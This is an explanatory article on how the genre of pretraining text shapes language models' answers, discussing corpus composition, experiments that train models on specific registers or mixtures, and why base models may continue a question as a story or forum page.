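# How the genre of training text shapes language models' answers to specialist questions

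## What does a language model do when it is given a question?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It can write by picking one continuation after another. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first train the underlying models to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then train them to hold a conversation.

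People ask language models specialist questions about drugs, contracts or telescopes, but most of the text the models learned from doesn't answer such questions. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) lists the amounts of different kinds of English text in HPLT v2, a public web corpus. It has about 695 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from wikis and information sites, 545 billion from news and blogs, 421 billion from advertising and commercial pages, 314 billion from forum discussions, and 100 billion from recipes and instructions. The kind of text a model learned from affects both the facts it holds and how it presents them, and a problem with either can make an answer useless.

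### Tokens and the training objective

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", split into D/EEP/SEE/K, and suggests that such splits make it harder for some models to count the letters in a word.

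Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise across the whole corpus. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really came next gets a little more probability. For a text x made of n tokens, the quantity that training pushes up is

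log P(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". *PretrainRL* (2026) writes the same sum with a minus sign, as a loss to minimise on average over the corpus.

Suppose a model is given the words "Long-term metformin use can lower vitamin". Metformin is a common diabetes drug, and taking it for years can lower a patient's vitamin B12. If the model gives probability 0.6 to the token "B" and then 0.9 to "12" (the numbers are invented), those two tokens add ln 0.6 + ln 0.9 ≈ −0.62 to the sum, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54 for "B12". Training raises the probability of whichever continuation appears in the corpus, whether "B12" or "C", because the sum has no term for medical accuracy.

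In a second invented case, the question "Which vitamin can run low on metformin?" occurs 100 times in a corpus. Another forum user's question follows it 60 times, the right answer 25 times, and a wrong answer 15 times. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 scores about −0.94 on average. A model that gives 0.90 to the right answer and 0.05 to each of the others scores about −2.27. The second model would be far more useful to a patient, but it predicts the corpus much less well, so pretraining moves away from it. Pretraining favours a correct answer only where a correct answer usually comes next.

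Predicting text is a different task from asserting that something is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of a phone keyboard, where "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna" regardless of what the person typing actually had for lunch. The paper argues that a good predictor of text should be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The usual term for fluent output that is false or unsupported is "hallucination".

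Kalai and colleagues extend that argument. They assume a corpus with no errors in it at all, and they turn the model into a crude judge of validity: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible wrong statements, and reject it otherwise. They then prove that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, and the judge's error rate is measured on a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and for a fact like a birthday, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, |V|/|E| is small too, so the bound depends mainly on the judge's error rate. Where nothing in the corpus separates true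 statements from false ones, the judge does badly and the model must generate errors. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues limit the claim to pretrained models, since later training can move a model away from the statistics of its corpus.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model, which has been through pretraining only, treats a question as the opening of a document. It may well supply the answer if the document looks like one in which answers follow questions. Early users of GPT-3 relied on this. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) got answers by placing questions and answers beneath a passage and letting the model continue the text, though accuracy varied with the type of question. Without such a layout, the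 model can produce something quite different. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows a base model continuing a request for three causes of the First World War as if it were part of a homework-help page.

Instruction tuning is later training on examples of requests followed by suitable responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes training text in which one marker precedes the user's words and another precedes the model's, so that the most likely continuation of a question becomes something that looks like a full reply. The model still predicts tokens. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses that human raters prefer. After that, the objective above no longer describes everything the model has learned to do.

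Almost everyone who uses a language model uses an instruction-tuned one. According to the same paper, language models caught on with the public when tuned versions appeared. Some developers do not release their base models. Microsoft withheld the base model of Phi-4, a decision that *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to safety concerns. Researchers still study base models because they show the effects of pretraining text most clearly. Those effects are now harder to see because recent web text contains a good deal of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that nobody can rule out such output in the training data of newer base models like Llama, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of it.

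A tuned model does not always answer better than its base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* found that the tuned version matched or beat its base in every family it compared. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) found the reverse on a task of recalling facts about places, people and companies, where a base model that completed sentences scored 0.684 and its tuned version, asked in chat, scored 0.568. The tasks differ a great deal, so neither result refutes the other, but the second shows that a polite and well-formed reply can come from the model that recalls less.

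### Genre, style, topic and domain

One fact can turn up in very different kinds of text. These four versions are invented:

| Genre | How the fact appears |
|---|---|
| Textbook | Long-term treatment with metformin is associated with reduced levels of vitamin B12. |
| Patient forum | 6 yrs on metformin and my feet were tingling, turns out my b12 was through the floor. get it tested!! |
| Clinical note | Type 2 DM, metformin 8 yrs. B12 low. Start replacement, recheck 3 months. |
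| Fiction | "It's the metformin," said Dr Hale, and slid the lab slip across the desk. "You've hardly any B12 left." |

The genre, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, changes from row to row. For example, a textbook is written to instruct students, and a note to remind the next doctor. Corpus linguists tend to say "register" where language processing researchers say "genre", and Myntti and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent.

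Style is the wording and sentence patterns of a text, as distinct from its content. Texts in the same genre often share a style because people writing in the same situation pick up the same habits, but style can change while the genre stays the same. A textbook written in sentences like "metformin can run down your B12" would have an informal style but would still be a textbook. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating style as the language habits of a person, group or period and register as variation that comes from the situation.

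All four rows share a topic, or subject matter (a drug and a vitamin), and a domain, the specialist area that the topic belongs to (medicine). The research literature uses "domain" much more loosely. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) called it an overloaded term, and it can cover genre, topic, medium or any mixture of these. This causes some confusion, because a finding that "domain matters" may be about medicine or about the way doctors write notes.

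Readers cannot always tell a text's genre from its words alone. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of about 9,100 sentences with one of 11 genres. The majority label matched the true source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence blocks. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from fiction. A question without context is similarly ambiguous. It might open an exam paper, a forum thread or a scene in a novel, so a base model has to spread its probability over continuations that fit each of them.

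### Three ways for an answer to fail

Suppose someone asks, "Which vitamin can run low in a person who takes metformin for years?" The correct answer is B12. A model can fail to give this answer for three reasons. The examples that follow are again invented.

The model may never have learned the fact. If the corpus mentions metformin only in passing, say in news about drug prices, the model may answer "vitamin D" because "D" often follows "vitamin". Kalai and colleagues studied the extreme case of arbitrary facts, which no one could guess from a pattern. They showed that after pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, less some small corrections. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan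 Turing, is that the number of items seen only once helps estimate how many remain unseen. Medical facts are less arbitrary than birthdays, and a model might infer B12 from what it has learned about how the gut absorbs vitamins, so the bound probably applies only to the more isolated facts of a specialty.

Sometimes a language model has learned a fact but doesn't give it when asked. For example, the model completes the textbook opening "Long-term treatment with metformin is associated with reduced levels of vitamin" with "B12", but responds to the question with "I was wondering the same thing, my appointment is on Tuesday." In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish this failure from not having learned the fact by having the model complete the passage the fact came from and also asking about the fact in several phrasings. The strongest of their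 13 models could reproduce 95–98% of the facts, which came from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

The remaining failure is faithful imitation of text that was inaccurate or invented. A supplement seller has filled hundreds of pages with the claim that metformin "burns up vitamin C", and the model answers "vitamin C", which is a good prediction of the text but a false answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and contains 817 questions written to provoke them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested gave a true but uninformative answer, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In general, the largest models of that time were the least truthful on these questions. The best model gave true answers to 58% of them, compared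 with 94% for a person. Part of that gap arose because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. The scores are also out of date. Kalai and colleagues report that training after pretraining reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, while base models may still replicate the errors in their corpora.

A reader cannot tell from an answer such as "vitamin D" or "vitamin C" which failure produced it, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Calderon and colleagues suggest more data or a larger model when the fact is missing, and changes to later training when the model has the fact but cannot access it. Neither remedy obviously helps when the error comes from a supplement seller's pages, which a larger model would only predict better. The failures can also overlap. If a corpus contains both the textbook and the sales pages, the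 model has learned both claims, and which one it gives may depend on the genre that the prompt resembles.

### Two ways of testing an answer

Researchers can test a model by giving it fixed options and checking which one it assigns the highest probability. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each option, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens given the question, as in the training objective, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Because a plain sum puts long options at a disadvantage, many testers divide it by the number of characters in the option. The tester can score the full answers ("vitamin B12", "vitamin D") one at a time, or list them in the prompt and score the letters A to D. Small models have mostly not learned the lettered format, and it was the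 least informative one in Qian and colleagues' comparisons on models of 2 billion parameters.

The alternative is to have the model write its answer. It produces text token by token, either taking the likeliest token each time or drawing one at random according to the probabilities, and a person or another model then grades the result. This is slower, and the grading is open to dispute. Fixed options became the standard largely because a program can mark them. However, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, and that several models change rank when they have to write their answers. Outsiders cannot obtain the probabilities of closed models, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options by probability for open models and uses written answers for closed ones.

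The two methods can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose that after the metformin question a base model gives a probability of 0.02 to "B12", 0.01 to "D", 0.005 to "C" and 0.40 to the opening of another forum post. The fixed-option test compares only the first three and marks the model correct. When the model writes freely, it most often produces the forum post. Sampled at random, its output would begin with "B12" about once in fifty attempts. The fixed-option test also misses narrative continuation, in which a model carries the prompt on as a story, because the story is never among the options. One of the scores that Qian and colleagues compare, the probability of the correct answer without reference to the alternatives, does fall when most of the probability goes elsewhere, but plain accuracy does not. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a dozen kinds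 of web text and scored them mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks, so their results concern which option a model ranks highest. A model that would have answered with a story could still score well.

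## Does the genre of the training text change which questions a model can answer?

The genre of the training text does change which questions a small model can answer. When researchers trained otherwise identical models on different kinds of web text, the models did well on different questions. How-to pages, for example, helped with everyday physical problems but did almost nothing for exam questions on subjects such as anatomy. It is much harder to tell how much of this effect comes from genre itself, because kinds of text also differ in subject, in how carefully people wrote them and, for old books, in scanning quality.

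### What web corpora contain

A corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens is too large for anyone to read, so researchers sort it with a classifier, a small model that labels each document. The HPLT v2 corpus comes with labels for nine registers, some with subclasses. Besides wikis, news, advertising, forums and instructions, Myntti and colleagues count 416 billion tokens of opinion (such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons), 306 billion of machine-translated text, 32 billion of interviews and speeches, and 20 billion of song lyrics and poems. A document can have several labels, so these figures overlap. The label "Narrative" covers news and blogs, which is a little misleading because news alone accounts for 404 billion tokens.

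Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages by topic and format. Their system, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. Format covers a page's style, purpose and place of publication, so it is close to genre. Wettig and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels that a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to a sample of pages. Where the large model labelled a page's format with fairly high confidence, the small classifier's label matched about 92% of the time.

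Personal blogs make up 22.9% of this corpus, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, academic writing 2.7% and creative writing 1.9%. Forums with a question-and-answer layout, such as Stack Exchange, account for 0.8%, and FAQ pages for 0.4%. Topic and format are nearly independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (each fully determines the other). Health pages make up 6.5% of the corpus, so if they take the question-and-answer layout no more often than other pages do, health questions with answers beneath them would make up roughly 0.05% of it.

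Developers often group web pages automatically by the similarity of their contents. When Wettig and colleagues did this, the groups matched topic (0.46 on the same scale) much more closely than format (0.13). A developer who uses such groups to balance a corpus may get a sensible mix of subjects but have very little control over genre.

Neither set of labels measures how much a page reads like a story. A personal blog, for example, might recount a divorce or compare vacuum cleaners. This property is called narrativity, the degree to which a text has agents, events in sequence and a described setting. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored the narrativity of about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens.

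Each passage received eleven ratings and a count of its events. Five ratings concern characters, including conflict and "focalization", which is how far the reader sees events through one person's eyes. Four concern the setting, including how concrete the language is and how firmly the passage fixes a time or place. The other two concern whether neighbouring events follow each other in time and whether one leads to the other. People rated 400 passages, a language model rated another 25,000, and small classifiers trained on the language model's ratings scored the rest. The classifiers agreed with human ratings of character and setting about as well as human raters agreed with one another.

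Reddit posts and the books of Project Gutenberg, a free online library, scored high on focalization and conflict and low on specifying a time. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. Among topics, history resembled Wikipedia, while pages about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on focalization. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization. Tutorials used concrete language but scored low on most other features of a story.

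Individual texts vary widely around these averages. If the spread of the whole collection is set to 1, the average spread was 0.89 within a single format and 0.96 within a single source. Software documentation was fairly uniform, at 0.31, but creative writing (1.01) and Reddit (1.09) varied more than the collection as a whole. Adding more Reddit text to a corpus would therefore add some vivid first-person stories along with a lot of text that contains no story.

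The survey can't show what share of Dolma is narrative, because Johnson and colleagues drew three quarters of their passages from text that an earlier classifier had marked as probable narrative. They also left out Dolma's scientific papers, academic abstracts, mathematics, code, and question-and-answer pages, which would contain much of the specialist text. They trained no models on the passages, so the survey describes training text but doesn't test its effect on models.

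### One model for each kind of text

Myntti and colleagues tested that difference most directly. They drew twelve samples from HPLT v2: one for each of the nine registers, one for news, one for descriptions of a thing or person (a subclass of informational text), and one for hybrid pages that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and information. On each sample they trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters, with the same design and settings, up to 100 billion tokens. A few samples were smaller than that, so the model went through them more than once, about five times for song lyrics. They avoided the more heavily cleaned version of the corpus in case the cleaning rules had removed more of one register than another.

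They then gave every model nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- PIQA has questions about handling everyday objects.
- SIQA has questions about social situations.
- In WinoGrande, the model must work out which of two candidates a pronoun refers to.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a short passage and a choice of endings.
- ARC consists of school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set.
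- OpenBookQA has questions that take several steps of reasoning.
- CommonsenseQA tests general knowledge of the world.
- MMLU covers 57 subjects, such as anatomy and US politics, and is the nearest of the nine to a test of specialist knowledge.

The table gives two averages for some of the models. The first counts each benchmark once. The second, which the testing software produces by default, counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate benchmark, so MMLU accounts for most of that average.

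| Training text | Each benchmark counted once | Mostly MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of registers | 0.475 | 0.332 |
| Hybrid of instructions and information | 0.465 | 0.315 |
| Unfiltered corpus | 0.457 | 0.328 |
| Descriptions | 0.452 | 0.330 |
| Opinion | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| How-to and instructions | 0.447 | 0.294 |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 0.441 | 0.297 |
| Wikis and information sites | 0.437 | 0.334 |
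| Discussion forums | 0.431 | 0.298 |
| News only | 0.418 | 0.305 |
| Advertising | 0.393 | 0.277 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 | 0.271 |

Whether how-to text is good training material depends on the questions. Among the models that Myntti and colleagues trained, the how-to model outperformed almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but ranked among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The information-site model led on MMLU and the Challenge set of ARC but did poorly or moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

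The how-to model probably scored poorly on MMLU because it never learned the facts. Recipes and repair guides contain plenty of practical advice, such as whether to loosen a stuck jar lid with hot water or ice (an invented question in the style of PIQA), but hardly any anatomy. This is as much a difference in subject as in genre, and the experiment can't separate the two. A manual for surgeons, for example, would also be how-to text but would contain a lot of anatomy.

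The Narrative model did well on questions about social situations and pronouns but barely beat chance on ARC Challenge. Narrative here means mostly journalism and blogs, and the experiment had no sample of novels, so these results don't show that stories teach social understanding and no science. The news-only model had a lower average score than the broader Narrative model (0.418 against 0.441) but beat it on MMLU and ARC Challenge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to newspapers covering politics, business and science. The Narrative model's strength on social questions probably came from its blogs and other non-news pages, or from the mixture of these with news.

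Opinion text did better than expected. It helped most with social situations, pronouns and CommonsenseQA, perhaps because someone reviewing a product or complaining about a neighbour has to explain what things are for and what people want from them. It also helped in the second half of the experiment, when Myntti and colleagues mixed registers in equal parts. A mix of how-to pages, descriptions and hybrids averaged 0.466. Adding opinion text raised this to 0.475, the best result of all. Adding narrative text then lowered it slightly to 0.472, and adding forum discussions lowered it further to 0.464. All five mixes they tried beat the unfiltered corpus, and the best two also beat FineWeb, a widely used web corpus whose makers had tested dozens of filters to choose its contents.

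The fall after adding forum discussions may have happened because the forum text was bad for the model or because it replaced better text. Every model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so adding a sixth register cut each of the others from a fifth of the total to a sixth. Myntti and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about large models. Judging by the number of options in each benchmark, blind guessing would average about 0.31 in the first column, so even the best combination is only part of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On MMLU the average model scored just under 0.30, where guessing would score 0.25. The models trained on lyrics, advertising and machine translations did worse than chance on ARC Challenge. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a small gap like the one between opinion (0.447) and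 narrative (0.441) might change if someone repeated the training. All the text was English, and all the benchmarks were multiple choice.

### Tuning the mixture to a test

Few developers would train a model on one genre. They have a corpus that contains everything and must decide how much of each kind to keep. Wettig and colleagues turned this into a prediction problem. They drew up 512 random mixtures of the 24 formats and trained a tiny model on each, with 50 million parameters and one billion tokens. For each tiny model they measured how well it predicted the correct answers to a benchmark, using

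bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | prompt) / length of the answer in bytes

where a lower value is better. They fitted a statistical model that estimates this number from the mixture alone, and then searched it for the mixture with the lowest value. The search could increase a format to at most 6.5 times its normal share, so that the corpus would not run out of it. They did the same for topics. Finally, they trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens, following the recommended mixtures.

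The training text that suited MMLU was very different from the text that suited HellaSwag, the other target benchmark. The table shows the percentage of the text in each of several formats.

| Format | Original corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Encyclopedic and reference articles | 3.6 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
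| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

For MMLU, the search raised the share of academic writing nearly to the limit and tripled that of question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it reduced both and made tutorials a fifth of the corpus. The gains were modest. The MMLU mixture raised accuracy on MMLU from 30.3% to 32.0% but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.5% to 56.3%. The HellaSwag mixture raised accuracy on HellaSwag to 60.6% and on MMLU slightly, to 31.1%.

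These results get closer to isolating genre than those of Myntti and colleagues, because Wettig and colleagues could change format and topic separately. Changing only the topics brought the MMLU score to 32.3%, mainly by raising science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 26.3%. Changing only the formats achieved nearly as much. Changing both, by multiplying the two sets of proportions together, brought the score to 33.2%, which suggests that format has an effect beyond that of topic. The separation is imperfect, though, because a corpus with six times as much academic writing will also contain more science.

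The two experiments mostly agree. In both, instructional text helped with HellaSwag, and encyclopedic or informational text helped with MMLU. They appear to disagree about forums, which Myntti and colleagues found rather weak, but they categorize forums differently. WebOrganizer separates forums with a question-and-answer layout from ordinary comment sections, and the MMLU mixture left the share of comment sections almost unchanged (8.3% to 8.7%). Question-and-answer text ought to help, though it is scarce in most specialist fields. Such text still made up only 2.4% of the MMLU mixture, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the gain it produced.

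Wettig and colleagues also studied filters that developers use to select "high-quality" pages. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, scores each page for educational value, and training on its top-scoring pages raised the average over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. Filtering also changed the mix of genres, increasing the share of encyclopedic and reference articles from 3.6% of the text to 15.2%. To see how much the mix mattered, Wettig and colleagues copied the filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each combination. This gave 84% of the gain on average and 73% of it on MMLU, so much of the filter's benefit comes from favoring certain subjects and genres.

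A second filter, DCLM-fasttext, favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. Copying its proportions produced only 35% of its average gain. The rest presumably came from choosing better pages within each genre. Wettig and colleagues give spelling mistakes and factual errors as examples of what their categories would miss.

A gain on HellaSwag may also be weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. Many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, a site whose how-to articles are one of WebOrganizer's examples of a tutorial. Training on more tutorials may teach a model more about household tasks, or it may just make the model better at predicting sentences of that kind. The search was guided by the probability of the correct answer's exact words, which would rise in either case. Wettig and colleagues add that their predictions rest on fairly few small training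 runs and may not hold for larger models.

### Adding novels to an encyclopedia

Neither experiment provides much evidence about fiction, but Roland and So (2026) tested its effect directly in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, using BERT, an older type of model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it, whereas a model like GPT predicts what comes next. Roland and So trained one BERT model on two billion words of Wikipedia, and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, an e-book site.

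On Wikipedia articles that neither model was trained on, the Wikipedia-only model predicted the hidden word correctly 65% of the time and the mixed model 63%. On unseen novels, the Wikipedia-only model scored 54% and the mixed model 66%. Replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with fiction therefore lowered accuracy by two points on Wikipedia articles and raised it by twelve on novels. The two-point drop may have nothing to do with fiction, because the mixed model was trained on half a billion fewer words of Wikipedia, and replacing them with any other text might have lowered accuracy as much.

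Even within Wikipedia, the mixed model did better on a few dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "would", "know" and "want". Novels are full of people who talk, want things and wonder what might happen, and readers have to keep track of who "she" is across many sentences. This fits the finding that Narrative and opinion text helped with pronouns and social situations, although those samples contained few novels, if any. The mixed model did worse on personal names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which its performance fell most. In an encyclopedia, a name usually belongs to a particular person, and predicting it requires knowing something about them.

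Roland and So also had the models produce sentences by repeatedly hiding and replacing words at random. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue. The Wikipedia-only model produced sentences about chart positions, hockey fixtures and, in one case, elections to the "lok sabha" in British India in 1902, about fifty years before India had a parliamentary house of that name. That sentence has the form of an encyclopedia entry but is false, though random replacement isn't a fair test of the model's knowledge.

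None of this tests how well a model answers questions. A model can get better at predicting "she" in a biography without containing any more information about the biography's subject. The missing names also do not show that the mixed model would have answered fewer questions about people.

### Models trained only on old text

Some developers have trained models only on old text, which excludes modern facts and also whole genres, such as forum posts and software manuals. Talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, its developers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), compare it with a twin trained on modern web text using the same amount of computing. Talkie performs worse than the twin, but removing questions anachronistic for a reader in 1930 roughly halves the gap.

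The half that disappears is fairly easy to explain, because no model can learn a fact from a corpus written before anyone knew it. Two explanations seem plausible for much of the rest, and the first is scanning errors. Old books are added to a corpus using optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of a page into text. The software makes mistakes, and may, for instance, leave a word in two pieces if it was split at the end of a line. When a model is trained on such text, some of its training goes toward predicting the mistakes, and it may fail to learn a fact whose key word was garbled.

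The other explanation is the mix of subjects in the training text. Removing anachronistic questions leaves those that someone in 1930 could have answered, but few people may have written the answers down. A thousand modern websites for schoolchildren might explain in simple words why metal feels colder than wood, while a library of old books might explain it in only one physics textbook, among shelves of sermons, law reports and memoirs.

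Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a second model of this kind, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The corpus contains parliamentary debates, scientific papers and court proceedings, but 97.7% of it comes from one collection of scanned books from Harvard Library. They made about two and a half passes through the corpus during training because there was too little old text to avoid repeating it.

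Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment on HellaSwag that bears on the problem of tutorials. They first removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, leaving 5,362 about activities such as cooking, fishing and caring for animals. Then they had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite the questions as if for a reader before 1800, keeping the same kind of task and difficulty. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 usable questions. The table gives the percentage each model got right, with ARC Challenge for comparison.

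| Model | Training text | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters) | 1700–1913 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (13 billion) | Before 1931 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.55 billion) | Up to 2019 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion) | Up to 2025 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

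Changing the wording of the questions had a much larger effect than removing modern topics, which made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B, a modern model from Alibaba, led Talkie by 15 points on the questions about timeless activities, but by less than two on the same kind of question written in old-fashioned prose. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, led TypewriterLM by 12 points before the rewriting and by about one after it. The rewritten questions can't simply have been harder, because TypewriterLM did better on them. HellaSwag therefore measures, in good part, a model's familiarity with a style of writing, and the gains from tutorials in the WebOrganizer experiment may partly reflect the same kind of familiarity.

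The comparison has weaknesses. The 2,048 rewritten questions are fewer than half of the filtered set, and a different selection might have given different scores. The eighteenth-century prose is also a modern model's imitation. HellaSwag is about everyday activities, so it gives little idea of how much wording would matter for a pharmacology exam, for example. Removing modern material narrowed the gap between Talkie and its twin far more than it changed any HellaSwag score, probably because other tests depend more on facts. A fair test of an old model would need to score period style separately from substance.

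Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about historical events, requiring a written answer with the correct year and some further information. On events from before its cutoff, the base version of Talkie got 2.9% right and the instruction-tuned version 34.5%. TypewriterLM went from 0.9% to 6.2% with the better of its two kinds of instruction tuning. The base models had evidently learned some of these facts already but did not give them as answers, so their written answers understate how much they learned from the old books. Talkie's gain may slightly overstate how much its base model knew, because its developers used feedback from a modern AI system in the later training, which may have added modern knowledge.

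Some later text does get into the training data of these old-text models. Talkie could correctly name the US president in 1936, and TypewriterLM gave an answer that drew on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer to a library's practice of dating a journal by the year it began, which let later volumes pass the filter. Such leaks were rare in their tests, though. Under the strict standard, no old-text model correctly answered more than 0.1% of questions about events after the cutoff.

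A more serious difficulty is that old text differs from web text in more than age: it comes largely from printed books, it was scanned, and there is much less of it. Talkie's twin was trained with the same amount of computing, and removing anachronistic questions removes part of the effect of period. But the twin was trained on web pages and Talkie on print, so the remaining gap could come from genre, scanning errors, or subjects and habits of explanation that were rare before 1931. The rewritten HellaSwag questions do not separate these causes either, because a hearth and a long sentence are typical of both the period and its books.

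Separating these causes would take models trained on text that differs in one respect at a time. A developer could measure the effect of scanning errors by training one model on modern books and another on the same books with errors added. Comparing a model trained on old books with one trained on modern books on similar subjects, all cleanly transcribed, would show the effect of period. Comparing a model trained on modern books with one trained on modern web pages about the same subjects would come closest to showing the effect of genre, and both models could be tested on the same questions.

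## Why does a model sometimes continue a question as a story or a forum page?

A base model may continue a question as a story or a forum page because both contain questions, and a bare question rarely shows which kind of document it came from. A common account treats the model as if it first guessed the genre of the text and then predicted what would come next in that genre. This account fits the published examples well, but most of them involve everyday or school prompts, and very few involve specialist questions.

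### Inferring the kind of document

The account comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which seeks to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Wikipedia biographies typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has learned this pattern can supply the missing nationality.

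Xie and colleagues call the hidden property of the document its "concept", which is broader than genre. With genre in its place, their formula becomes

p(answer | question) = Σ_g p(g | question) × p(answer | question, g)

where the sum runs over all genres g. The first factor is the probability that a document containing this question belongs to genre g. The second is the probability that the answer comes next in a document of that genre. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is proportional to p(g) × p(question | g), the genre's share of the corpus multiplied by how likely the question is to occur in it.

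This is an idealisation. Xie and colleagues assume that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text exactly, and that every document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random generator. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples are added to the prompt. Each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the oddity of the prompt's layout, which jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name as no real biography would.

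The paper tested the theory only on a small artificial dataset. The hidden concepts were crucial to learning from examples there, but larger models also learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well. A theory about the training text alone cannot explain that difference.

Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a result in which the prediction error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and τ is the length of the context. Doubling the prompt's length halves this limit, so the limit allows the most error when the question is short. Another survey, *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), lists the more basic problem that it is unclear how a model would obtain its concepts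 from a corpus.

The formula holds for any corpus in which each document has one genre. A model that predicts such a corpus well will therefore produce roughly these probabilities, even if it doesn't explicitly compute the sum or represent genre internally.

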